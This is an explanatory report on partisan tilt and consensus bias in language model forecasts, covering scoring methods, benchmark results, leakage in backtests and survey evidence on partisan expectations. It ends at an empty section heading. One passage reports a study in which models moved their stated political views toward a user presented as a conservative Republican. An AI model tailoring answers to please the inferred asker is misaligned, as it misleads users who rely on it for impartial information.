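# Partisan and Consensus Bias in Language Model Forecasts

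## Language model forecasts and the two suspected biases

A language model forecaster is a language model that gives a probability for a future event, working alone or with search and other tools. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from very large collections of text, then go through further training, called post-training, which shapes how they answer. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical forecasting, which fits a mathematical model to tables of data, from judgmental forecasting, in which a forecaster weighs news articles, reports and past experience. Language models do the second kind. Until recently only people did it well, and the best of them are called superforecasters because of their exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to the 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters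 Are Here*, the best systems and the best people now perform too similarly to tell which are better.

Language models learn mostly from text written by people, so they are suspected of sharing two human faults. One is partisan tilt, where forecasts miss in the direction one political party would welcome or expect. The other is consensus bias, where a model repeats the prevailing view more than its accuracy warrants. Many studies have measured the political opinions that language models express, but very few have checked whether their forecasts err in one party's favour.

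### One question from prompt to score

Metaculus, a site where people post probabilities for well-defined events, opened the question *Which party will hold a plurality in the US House of Representatives* (2025) in March 2025. It concerned the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and closed the day before the vote. At one point in 2025, 373 people had taken part, and their combined forecast gave the Democrats an 80% chance. A crowd forecast is a combined human forecast like this one, whether it is the median on a forecasting site or the price on a prediction market. The question can also be worded as "Will the Democrats win the House?", which has an outcome that anyone can code as 1 for yes or 0 for no. It becomes a resolved question once the result is in.

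The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to paste the question and some background into a prompt and ask for one number between 0 and 1. Beyond that background, the model has only its training to draw on, which may stop many months before the election. Most serious systems add search. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten models on prediction-market questions, the model chooses at each step whether to search again or give a final forecast. For the House question, the searches would turn up polls, past midterm results, ratings of individual races and, unless the designer blocks them, market prices. *TimeSeek* withholds the prices and limits search to pages from before the forecast date. The date limit guards against leakage, which occurs when information about the outcome reaches a model through training text or search before it makes its forecast.

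Alur and colleagues run several such searches in parallel. Each agent, a copy of the model working independently, writes out its reasoning and gives a probability. A supervising agent identifies where the copies disagree, searches again to settle those points, and produces a single probability. Language models tend to hedge, giving perhaps 0.6 where 0.85 would be right, so the system finally applies a correction called Platt scaling, which moves the probability away from 0.5. The whole process takes minutes. When Astral Codex Ten asked a commercial system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it took five minutes and $8 to return a probability of 7%, with reasons and 212 sources.

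The Democrats won at least 258 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), so the outcome is 1. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists the final probabilities from several election models and markets. None is a language model, but they are scored the same way. Morris's own model was at 98%, the prediction market Polymarket at 94.5% and the election site Decision Desk HQ at 84%.

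### Brier score, calibration and signed error

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. For a single question with probability p and outcome o, it is (p − o)². Polymarket's 94.5% scores (0.945 − 1)², or 0.003, and Decision Desk HQ's 84% scores 0.026. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, that the score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster's real estimate is q but the stated figure is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The stated figure affects only the first term, which is lowest when p equals q.

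A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good calibration does not imply a Brier score of 0. Someone who gives 50% to each of a thousand fair coin tosses is about as well calibrated as anyone can be, and scores 0.25. A score of 0 requires giving 100% to the correct outcome every time, so Morris is mistaken in writing that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0.

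Squaring an error removes its direction, and Cho and Koshiyama (2026) point out in *OptimismBench* that the usual summary measures of calibration also add up errors without their sign. Signed error, the forecast probability minus the outcome (p − o), keeps the direction. Its sign on a single question is not informative about the forecaster, because the error cannot be positive if the event happened or negative if it did not. Only averages over many questions are informative, and how they are calculated matters, as an invented example with two forecasters shows.

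| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's signed error | B's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Democrats win the House? | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Will the Democrat win the governor's race in state X? | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Will the Republican win the Senate race in state Y? | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Will the Republican win the Senate race in state Z? | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
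| Will a new volcano erupt in Iceland this year? | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Both forecasters have a Brier score of 0.086 and a mean signed error of +0.06. Their calibration is also identical, because both used the same five probabilities and, for both, only the events given 0.9 and 0.6 happened. But A was nearly right wherever the Democrats won and far off wherever they lost, while B was the reverse. No score computed only from probabilities and outcomes can distinguish the two, because the difference depends on which party each outcome favours.

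If the small positive average in the example held over enough questions, it would amount to a yes bias, a tendency to give too high a probability to whatever event the question names. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found this bias in three real models, whose mean signed errors on 568 resolved questions were between +0.07 and +0.14. Cho and Koshiyama looked for a directional bias without waiting for outcomes, by asking 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, of failure in the same 60 scenarios. For fourteen of the models, the two figures added up to more than 100% on average. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but a yes bias would explain it just as well. The sum can also miss optimism, because a model that gave 90% to every success and 10% to every failure would total 100% and be counted as unbiased. If every question in a political audit asks whether the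 Democrats will win, a yes bias looks exactly like a tilt toward the Democrats.

### Partisan tilt is not opinion slant

Partisan tilt is systematic forecast error in the direction one party would welcome or expect. It equals the average of d × (p − o), where d is +1 if Democrats would welcome or expect a "yes" more than Republicans would, and −1 if the reverse. The average excludes questions with no direction, such as the volcano question in the table. On the table's other questions, A has a tilt of +0.15, toward the Democrats, and B has a tilt of −0.15, toward the Republicans. The error is systematic if the average stays away from zero over far more than four questions and over more than one election, since a single national swing can move every race the same way.

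Many questions name no party. For these, an auditor has to infer the partisan direction from the question's political charge, which is how strongly and in which direction it divides forecasters of the left and the right. The auditor also has to state whether direction means the outcome a party's supporters expect or the one they would welcome, because supporters of the party out of power may well expect a recession without wanting one. Surveys don't measure expectations directly, because some people answer to show party loyalty (expressive responding).

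Opinion slant is a model's leaning in the political views it expresses or favours, and it is distinct from partisan tilt. Suppose a model answers every policy question as a committed Democrat would, and gives the four races in the table 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Its errors toward the Democrats are −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, which sum to zero, so it has a strong opinion slant but no partisan tilt. Another model might decline to express any political view and still make the same forecasts as A.

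Studies of opinion give some reason to treat the two separately in practice. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire, and all landed to the left of the centre of parliament. On 48 Swiss referenda, the leading models mostly agreed best with centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda. That comparison covered eight models, too few to rule out a modest link. Opinion slant also shifts with the audience. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default but moved right when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican.

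Neither result concerns forecasts. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) is closer to forecasting because it deals with estimates of fact. Many models put the share of Americans with a favourable view of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, at 60–80% or more when polls showed a nearly even split. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on which poll was used. According to the paper, a difference in available information could explain the gap. The paper also compares the models' estimates with polls, not with the outcomes of events.

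An anecdote from the 2026 campaign is some evidence against a left-leaning bias in forecasts. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to read the polls and betting markets first, and all ten predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate, which the Democrats won. If left-leaning opinions directly shaped forecasts, the effect should have been largest when the chatbots had the least information. However, this is one question in a partisan newsletter, and the six chatbots may simply have guessed that nothing would change.

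### When agreeing with the crowd is a bias

Agreement with a crowd forecast is no fault in itself. A forecaster with nothing to add to an accurate market price does best to repeat it. Consensus bias means giving the prevailing view more weight than its accuracy justifies, and the definition can be made exact. Let m be the probability a model would give on its own, c the crowd forecast, and w the weight on the crowd, so that the final forecast is w × c + (1 − w) × m. Some value of w gives the lowest Brier score. It is

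w* = (M − X) / (M + K − 2X),

where M is the Brier score of the model's own estimates, K is the crowd's, and X is the average product of their signed errors. Consensus bias is a weight above w*.

Suppose the model scores 0.10 on its own, the crowd scores 0.08, and X is 0.07. The best weight on the crowd is then 0.75, and the blend scores 0.0775, slightly better than the crowd alone. Giving the crowd that much weight is sensible, but copying it outright would lose the small improvement that the model's own information provides. If the model's errors are just the crowd's errors with noise added, X equals the crowd's score, K, so the best weight is 1 and the model should copy the crowd.

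Alur and colleagues report results that show both situations. On a set of 76 prediction-market questions, the market price alone had a Brier score of 0.096. A model without search scored 0.116 on its own and 0.103 when it received the price, so it would have done better to copy the price exactly. With search, the system scored 0.085 on its own and 0.075 with the price, so copying the price would have made it less accurate. The set is small, but the point about weights does not depend on the exact figures.

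A forecast's closeness to the market cannot establish consensus bias. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given market data mostly stay near it, but it is unclear from this whether they stay too near. Scoring can also hide the bias. Karger and colleagues score forecasts on open market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it makes a model that copies the crowd look almost perfect, and the crowd's errors become visible only when questions resolve.

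The prevailing view may be the common line in press commentary, which a model absorbs in training or finds through search, rather than a numerical forecast. In that case, the formula has no value for c. The two biases can also occur together. If a crowd leans toward one party, a model that copies the crowd will lean the same way, whatever the model's own opinion slant.

### What "inherited from the training text" claims

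If a language model inherited either bias, then the bias exists, it resembles a bias in people, and the training text caused it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Showing that models have a bias requires the measures above and enough resolved questions to rule out chance. Comparing it with human bias also requires human forecasts of the same kind of question. Spiro sorted questions into five topics and compared the average error of three models with that of the human crowd in each. Across topics, the two sets of errors correlated at 0.87 for questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and at −0.28 for later ones. Spiro reads the early match as a sign that models took existing human biases from their training data, but five data points are weak support for that conclusion. The match could also arise even if models inherited no human biases,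 because both sets of errors are measured against the same outcomes, and a run of surprising events in one topic shifts them in the same direction.

To test whether text causes a bias, someone has to change the text and keep everything else the same. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) did this with text in the prompt in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*. They asked the same models about prediction markets on the control of Ukrainian cities, with and without a package of English-language material that included news. When this material pushed a forecast toward Russian capture, the push was wrong 64–72% of the time. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean toward Russian capture. This is the right design, but it tests the effect of text in a prompt, and running the same experiment on training text would require training new models.

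Post-training is the obvious alternative to pretraining text as the cause of bias. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training. The bias score fell in all five of Alibaba's Qwen models that they tested and rose in all four of Meta's Llama models.

### Many users, few models

A biased model can do more harm than a biased person because it passes the same error to everyone who consults it. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). A Pew survey from October found that 8% use them for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Neither figure measures how many people ask chatbots for forecasts, though Astral Codex Ten expects businesses and political consultants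 to start doing so.

Asking a chatbot again, or asking a second one, may help less than it seems to, because averaging tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) calculate that N forecasters whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies of one small model, with ρ at 0.70, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and at that correlation adding more copies could never raise the number above 1.43. Those copies were answering quiz questions, but Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between models from three different companies on real forecasting questions.

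## How accurate and well calibrated the forecasts are

Two ongoing contests compare language model systems with human experts at forecasting future events. By late 2026, neither had shown a difference in accuracy between the best systems and the experts.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses only yes/no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling templates with figures from public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. Dataset questions suit a forecaster who can look up many numbers quickly. Market questions more often concern one-off events and require judgment, though systems may be given the market's price when they answer.

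When Karger and colleagues launched the benchmark in *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the leading models did only about as well as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Superforecasters scored 0.081, according to Metaculus.

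By July 2026 that gap had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the results are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small lead for the superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

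The superforecasters in the comparison last gave forecasts in 2024, so they never saw the questions that today's systems answer. The institute compares the two by statistical extrapolation, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise theirs do better. It also notes that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are effectively dataset questions. Although Good Judgment supplies superforecasts to clients and has an interest in the result, its objections hold regardless. ForecastBench shows that the systems match individual experts, but a good team might still outperform them.

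The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but its results do not seem to be out yet. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as the evidence for parity.

### FutureEval

Metaculus runs the other contest, FutureEval, which uses up-to-date human forecasts. Hobbyists and companies enter bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, and the bots cannot see their answers. Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so it does not select the bots using the same questions on which it compares them with the professionals.

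On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 0.49 against 0.60.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Significant lead for professionals? |
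|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer gap of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The bots showed no clear progress until mid-2025, then nearly caught up by spring 2026. The change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to be meaningful.

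Some details favour the humans. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the spring, the bot team scored −2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions and +3.47 on 21 numeric questions, so its near-tie came partly from a type of question that most election forecasts don't include. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a more open contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first.

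Most of the leading systems in both contests are specialised and combine search with several models. Alexander puts ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. A bare model with no search is much weaker, and many of the calibration studies tested bare models.

### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score mixes up several things that an auditor wants to keep apart. The usual way to separate them is to group forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with what happened. If group k holds n_k of the N forecasts, with an average probability p_k and a share o_k that came true, and ō is the share of all the events that happened, then

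Brier score ≈ Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)²/N − Σ n_k(o_k − ō)²/N + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second, called resolution, rewards a forecaster for sorting events into groups that differ in how often they happen. The last depends only on the questions and equals the score from answering every question with the overall rate, or base rate.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gives enough detail to work out these components for a real model. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and had a Brier score of 0.227, which is the base-rate term (0.241) plus the calibration penalty (0.020) minus resolution (0.034). Changing every probability to match how often the events in its group happened would improve the score only to 0.207, and perhaps 0.006 of the penalty is due to chance, because the groups are small.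 The model's larger weakness was in telling likely events from unlikely ones, which adjusting its probabilities would not fix.

Li, Li and Cong (2026) found similarly thin margins in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* They gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions without search or background information. On the more recent half, always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192, while a mid-sized Qwen model did no better than the base rate and a small one did worse. The Claude models' margin may overstate their forecasting ability, because this half includes events from before three of them finished training.

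### Overconfidence, yes bias and longer reasoning

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. In Nel's data, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5%, and seven of them happened. It gave 20 events a probability above 90%, and only 14 of them happened.

Nel reports far worse overconfidence in four other models, but at least one of those results is probably a measurement error. The models had to answer yes or no and then give the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% for only one question in 300, yet about 65% of its answers were right on a set where 60% of the outcomes were no. It must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that answer. Scoring that figure as the probability of yes would make a good forecast look terrible.

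Correcting calibration helps real systems. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from early 2025, the Brier score on yes/no questions improved by 0.016. But the direction of the correction varies. In Alur and colleagues' system it moves probabilities away from 50%, whereas Claude's extreme forecasts in Nel's test needed to move toward 50%. One likely reason is that the system's searches justify more extreme probabilities, but combining several forecasts tends to pull the result back toward the middle. A correction fitted to one system could therefore make another's forecasts worse.

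Yes bias (giving events too high a probability) is different from overconfidence (making forecasts too extreme). Spiro describes all three models in that study as overconfident in the middle of the range, because events they put near 50% happened less than half the time. This is yes bias, since a forecast of 50% cannot be too extreme. Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern in Nel's data, where 12 of the 34 events it put between 50% and 60% happened. Its mean signed error over all 300 questions was about +0.04, smaller than for any of the three models Spiro measured.

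It is unclear whether longer reasoning improves calibration. Nel attributes GPT-5.2's poor result to extended reasoning, but that conclusion depends on the doubtful figures. Two other papers report conflicting results, though neither concerns forecasts. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning raised confidence more than correctness in small models working on problems designed to mislead them. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports the opposite for problems with several correct answers.

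*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that, in the model it examined, the answer was mostly settled before any reasoning began and confidence did not depend on the reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by a small but real amount. Results from Metaculus's own bots, which share one prompt and one news service, are consistent with this. In spring 2026, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 points against the other Metaculus bots with reasoning set to high and 6.47 without that setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.94 with it and 6.20 without. Both differences are within the margin of error. A long and careful-looking rationale is therefore weak evidence of a good forecast, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also warns.

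### Politics and other subjects

Models forecast politics about as well as they forecast other subjects. In the test by Li and colleagues, five of the six models scored slightly better on the 64 politics questions than on the whole set. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on politics, scoring 0.219 compared with 0.192 overall (lower is better).

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 25 questions in each of six subjects. Without news, GPT-5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21 on politics, compared with 0.28 on sports and 0.14 on geopolitics. Adding ten news snippets per question improved its politics score to 0.18 but worsened Claude 3.7's from 0.22 to 0.26. The figures for GPT-4.1 look unreliable. It reportedly got 88% of geopolitics questions right with a Brier score of 0.40, but the worst possible score at that accuracy is 0.34 if its stated figures were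 probabilities of yes and fell on the same side of 50% as its answers.

Karkar and Chopra also describe how news can mislead a model. One model first predicted, citing precedent, that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After receiving headlines from April and May that described such an increase as likely, it wrongly predicted that they would. An error like this could be mistaken for partisan bias if the headlines favored one party.

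Comparing subjects by Brier score alone is risky, because some subjects have more predictable outcomes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.172 on Nel's 24 election questions, better than its 0.193 on sports. But only about a fifth of the election questions resolved yes, so answering 21% to all of them would have scored 0.165. The equivalent constant answer on sports would have scored 0.227, so the model beat the constant answer on sports but not on elections. On politics and company questions combined, Nel's totals imply a score of about 0.265, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. These samples are too small to rank subjects with confidence, but they show that a good score on elections may reflect easy questions.

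### Conditional questions

Many political questions are conditional, such as whether there will be a recession if the Democrats win. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions around November 2025, and that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought that models were still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and the institute is preparing a new test. Alexander's account is second-hand and gives no figures, so the size of the weakness is unknown.

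The questions are also hard to score. Once the Democrats have won, nobody can check a forecast of what would have followed a Republican victory.

An accurate conditional forecast can look partisan as well. Suppose a model gives these probabilities before an election:

| | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats win | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Republicans win | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The chance of a recession is 0.24/0.60, or 40%, if the Democrats win, and 0.06/0.40, or 15%, if the Republicans do. This gap could appear even in a forecast that assumes the election result makes no difference to the economy. As Alexander points out in a similar case, an economy that is already weak under a Republican president could both help the Democrats win and stay weak afterwards. In that case, an auditor who treats the gap as partisan tilt would be marking down a correct forecast.

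### Why tests on past events flatter models

Waiting for events to resolve is slow, so many studies ask models to forecast events that are already over. The models may then see information from after the forecast date, and date limits on searches do not prevent this leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. For instance, a missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. Other pages were old articles with new headlines in a sidebar, or showed the wrong date.

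El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions. With pages free of later information, the model scored 0.242, no better than with no pages. Its score improved to 0.108 with the leaking pages. All 93 questions were chosen because a search had turned up the answer, so the improvement on an average question would be smaller. Still, 0.108 is close to the scores that studies have presented as expert-level.

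Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. The answer had to be yes, because the question could not resolve to "no" until 2036.

Leakage through training text is harder to measure. A common check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. It flagged four of five leading models for leakage on questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, where leakage was impossible. Models have more information about the months just before their cutoff, so they do better on events soon after it than on later ones. With better methods, Zhang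 and Stadie found no significant leakage near the cutoff in five models that the simple check would have flagged.

Where leakage does occur, even a little can make a forecast look much more accurate. Zhang and Stadie treat a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the outcome, with a weight w on the outcome. The error shrinks to (1 − w) times its honest size, and the squared error to (1 − w)² times. For example, an honest forecast of 0.4 for an event that happened has a squared error of 0.36. If w is 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.7 and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

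The same arithmetic applies to partisan tilt, which is an average of signed errors. With w at 0.5 on every question, a tilt of 0.10 would be measured as 0.05. The largest corrections also fall on surprising results, such as election upsets, where a tilted forecaster would otherwise be most visibly wrong. Testing a model on elections in its training text can therefore make it look both more accurate and less partisan than it is. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work, according to the research that Metaculus reviewed. Live contests such as ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid the problem because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are made.

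### How a good average hides opposite errors

A live contest still pools questions whose outcomes favour different parties. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to each of 200 political events, half of which would favour the Democrats and half the Republicans.

| A "yes" favours | Questions | Forecast | Events that happened | Mean signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 100 | 0.60 | 50 | +0.10 | 0.26 |
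| Republicans | 100 | 0.60 | 70 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| Both together | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 0 | 0.24 |

The pooled forecasts are perfectly calibrated and show no yes bias, yet they have a partisan tilt of +0.10. Platt scaling would not change them, because it is fitted only to the pooled record, which is already calibrated. In the decomposition of the Brier score, the tilt appears as missing resolution, because the model did not separate events that happened half the time from events that happened 70% of the time.

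Forecasting 50% for one group and 70% for the other would remove the tilt but improve the Brier score only from 0.24 to 0.23. Shifting a correct probability by δ adds δ² to the expected score, so a ten-point tilt adds 0.01 and a five-point tilt adds 0.0025. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025 was 0.02. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions were political, a ten-point tilt on those questions would add 0.002 to the overall score, so a system could have this tilt and still match the superforecasters.

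## How party loyalty shapes what people expect

For decades, survey researchers have measured partisan expectations, mostly by asking supporters of each party who will win the next election and what will happen to the economy. Some respondents may exaggerate their answers to show support for their party (expressive responding), but the partisan pattern is regular enough that a language model could have learned it from human writing.

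### Expecting the preferred candidate to win

In US presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, about 80% of each major candidate's supporters expected that candidate to win. *Political Attitudes and Inflation Expectations* (Gillitzer, Prasad and Robinson, 2019) reports that 87% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected Barack Obama to win in 2008, while 66% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats expected Donald Trump to win in 2016. Facts matter as well as loyalty, since Trump trailed in the 2016 polls and a third of Republicans did not expect him to win.

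Pooling the two sides' expectations partly cancels their errors. In state-level presidential races from 1952 to 2008, asking voters who they expected to win predicted the results better than asking how they would vote.

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2020), in *Political Polarization and Expected Economic Outcomes*, surveyed more than 5,000 Americans two weeks before the 2020 election and asked them to put probabilities on the result. On average, Republicans gave Trump a 76% chance of winning and Democrats gave Joe Biden 74%. More than a fifth of Republicans and almost 15% of Democrats were certain that their candidate would win.

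These averages overstate the effect of loyalty because both come from people who were asked about their own candidate. A random half of the sample estimated Trump's chance and the other half estimated Biden's, and the two sets of answers add up to more than 100%.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's chance, asked about Trump | 76.0% | 39.2% |
| Biden's chance, asked about Biden | 46.5% | 74.3% |
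| Total | 122.5% | 113.5% |

People gave a candidate a higher chance when the question named him, much like the yes bias that Spiro found in language models. Averaging the two wordings removes most of this effect. Republicans then give Trump about a 65% chance and Democrats give Biden about 68%, so the parties are 32 points apart rather than 50.

A gap that wide means at least one party's forecast was far off, but we can't tell from the gap which one. Loyalty can push a forecast in the right direction, and the Democrats' 68% may have been reasonable or even too low. Biden won, and the polls that Coibion and colleagues showed to some respondents had him 10 to 12 points ahead.

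### Inflation expectations and the presidency

Coibion and colleagues also asked what would happen to the economy under each candidate. Republicans expected inflation and unemployment each to be 3 percentage points lower under Trump than under Biden. Democrats expected inflation to be 2.5 points lower and unemployment 3 points lower under Biden, according to UT Austin News' *Republicans and Democrats Expect Their Candidate to Win*. Presidents seem to have little effect on the economy over a single year, so both groups probably exaggerated the difference.

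Yet when the question did not mention the election result, supporters of the two parties gave similar economic forecasts. Suppose both groups expect inflation of x if their own candidate wins. Republicans give Trump a 76% chance and expect inflation to be 3 points higher if he loses, so their overall forecast is x + 0.24 × 3, or x + 0.72. Democrats give their candidate a 74% chance and expect inflation to be 2.5 points higher if Trump wins, so their overall forecast is x + 0.26 × 2.5, or x + 0.65. These forecasts are close because each side is confident of winning. An overall forecast could conceal a language model's partisan tilt in the same way, since a model that favoured either party would give much the same figure.

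In the University of Michigan's monthly Survey of Consumers, supporters of the president's party expect less inflation over the next 12 months than supporters of the opposition. *Partisan Expectations and COVID-Era Inflation* (Binder, Kamdar and Ryngaert, 2024) puts the gap at about 1.0 percentage point before 2020 and 2.5 points since, after adjusting for sex, education and home ownership. For inflation over the next five to ten years, the gap grew from 0.5 to 0.8 points. Democrats expected less inflation than Republicans under Obama, Republicans expected less after Trump's election in 2016, and Democrats expected less again after Biden's in 2020.

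The widest divergence in this survey came as inflation surged in 2021, from below 2% to above 5% by the middle of the year. Democrats' expectations stayed almost flat through 2021 and 2022, while Republicans' rose sharply. By the end of 2021, Republicans expected 5.5 points more inflation over the coming year than Democrats did, according to Brookings' *Political party affiliation and inflation expectations*. Under Trump, Democrats had expected about 1.3 points more than Republicans. Binder and colleagues estimate that since 2020, each extra point of actual inflation has gone with a 0.6-point rise in Republicans' year-ahead expectations and a 0.2-point rise in Democrats'.

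Economists call the Democrats' inflation expectations "anchored" because they stayed near the central bank's 2% target. Central banks like anchored expectations, but such expectations can still be inaccurate. Republicans' expectations followed actual inflation more closely than those of Democrats or professional forecasters, but that doesn't mean they predicted future inflation better. Finding out which party made larger errors would require comparing each forecast with inflation a year later.

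DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Inflation Expectations*, found that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' inflation expectations reversed after the 2024 election. They surveyed 1,500 people in August, and more than 1,100 of them answered again in November and December. Democrats' average expectation rose by about 2.7 points, to about 4%. Republicans' fell by 4.88 points, to −1.74%, so on average they expected prices to fall. These changes imply that Republicans had expected almost 2 points more inflation than Democrats in August and nearly 6 points less after the election. Independents' expectations barely changed.

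The question's format may have affected the exact sizes. Respondents first chose between inflation and deflation and then typed a number, and some may have chosen "deflation" when they meant that inflation would slow. The format is less likely to explain the direction of the change, because the same people answered both times. The change also came before Trump took office or changed any policy.

*Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Wang, Koh and Monninger, 2026) studied 12 presidential elections since 1980 and found that such reversals occur mostly in expectations about the nation. After the 2024 election, Republicans lowered their estimated chance of a rise in national unemployment by 11.2 points, but their estimated chance of losing their own jobs changed much less. People know more about their own jobs, so party loyalty probably affects those expectations less.

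In the study, party explains at most 10% of the variation in people's expectations about the national economy, less than differences in personal circumstances do. Most of the older surveys did not record party, so Wang and colleagues inferred it from characteristics such as age, income and region. Where they could check, the inference was right only 57% of the time. Their statistical model allows for these errors, but the simpler before-and-after comparisons do not, so they probably understate the true gaps.

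### Whether the two parties are equally biased

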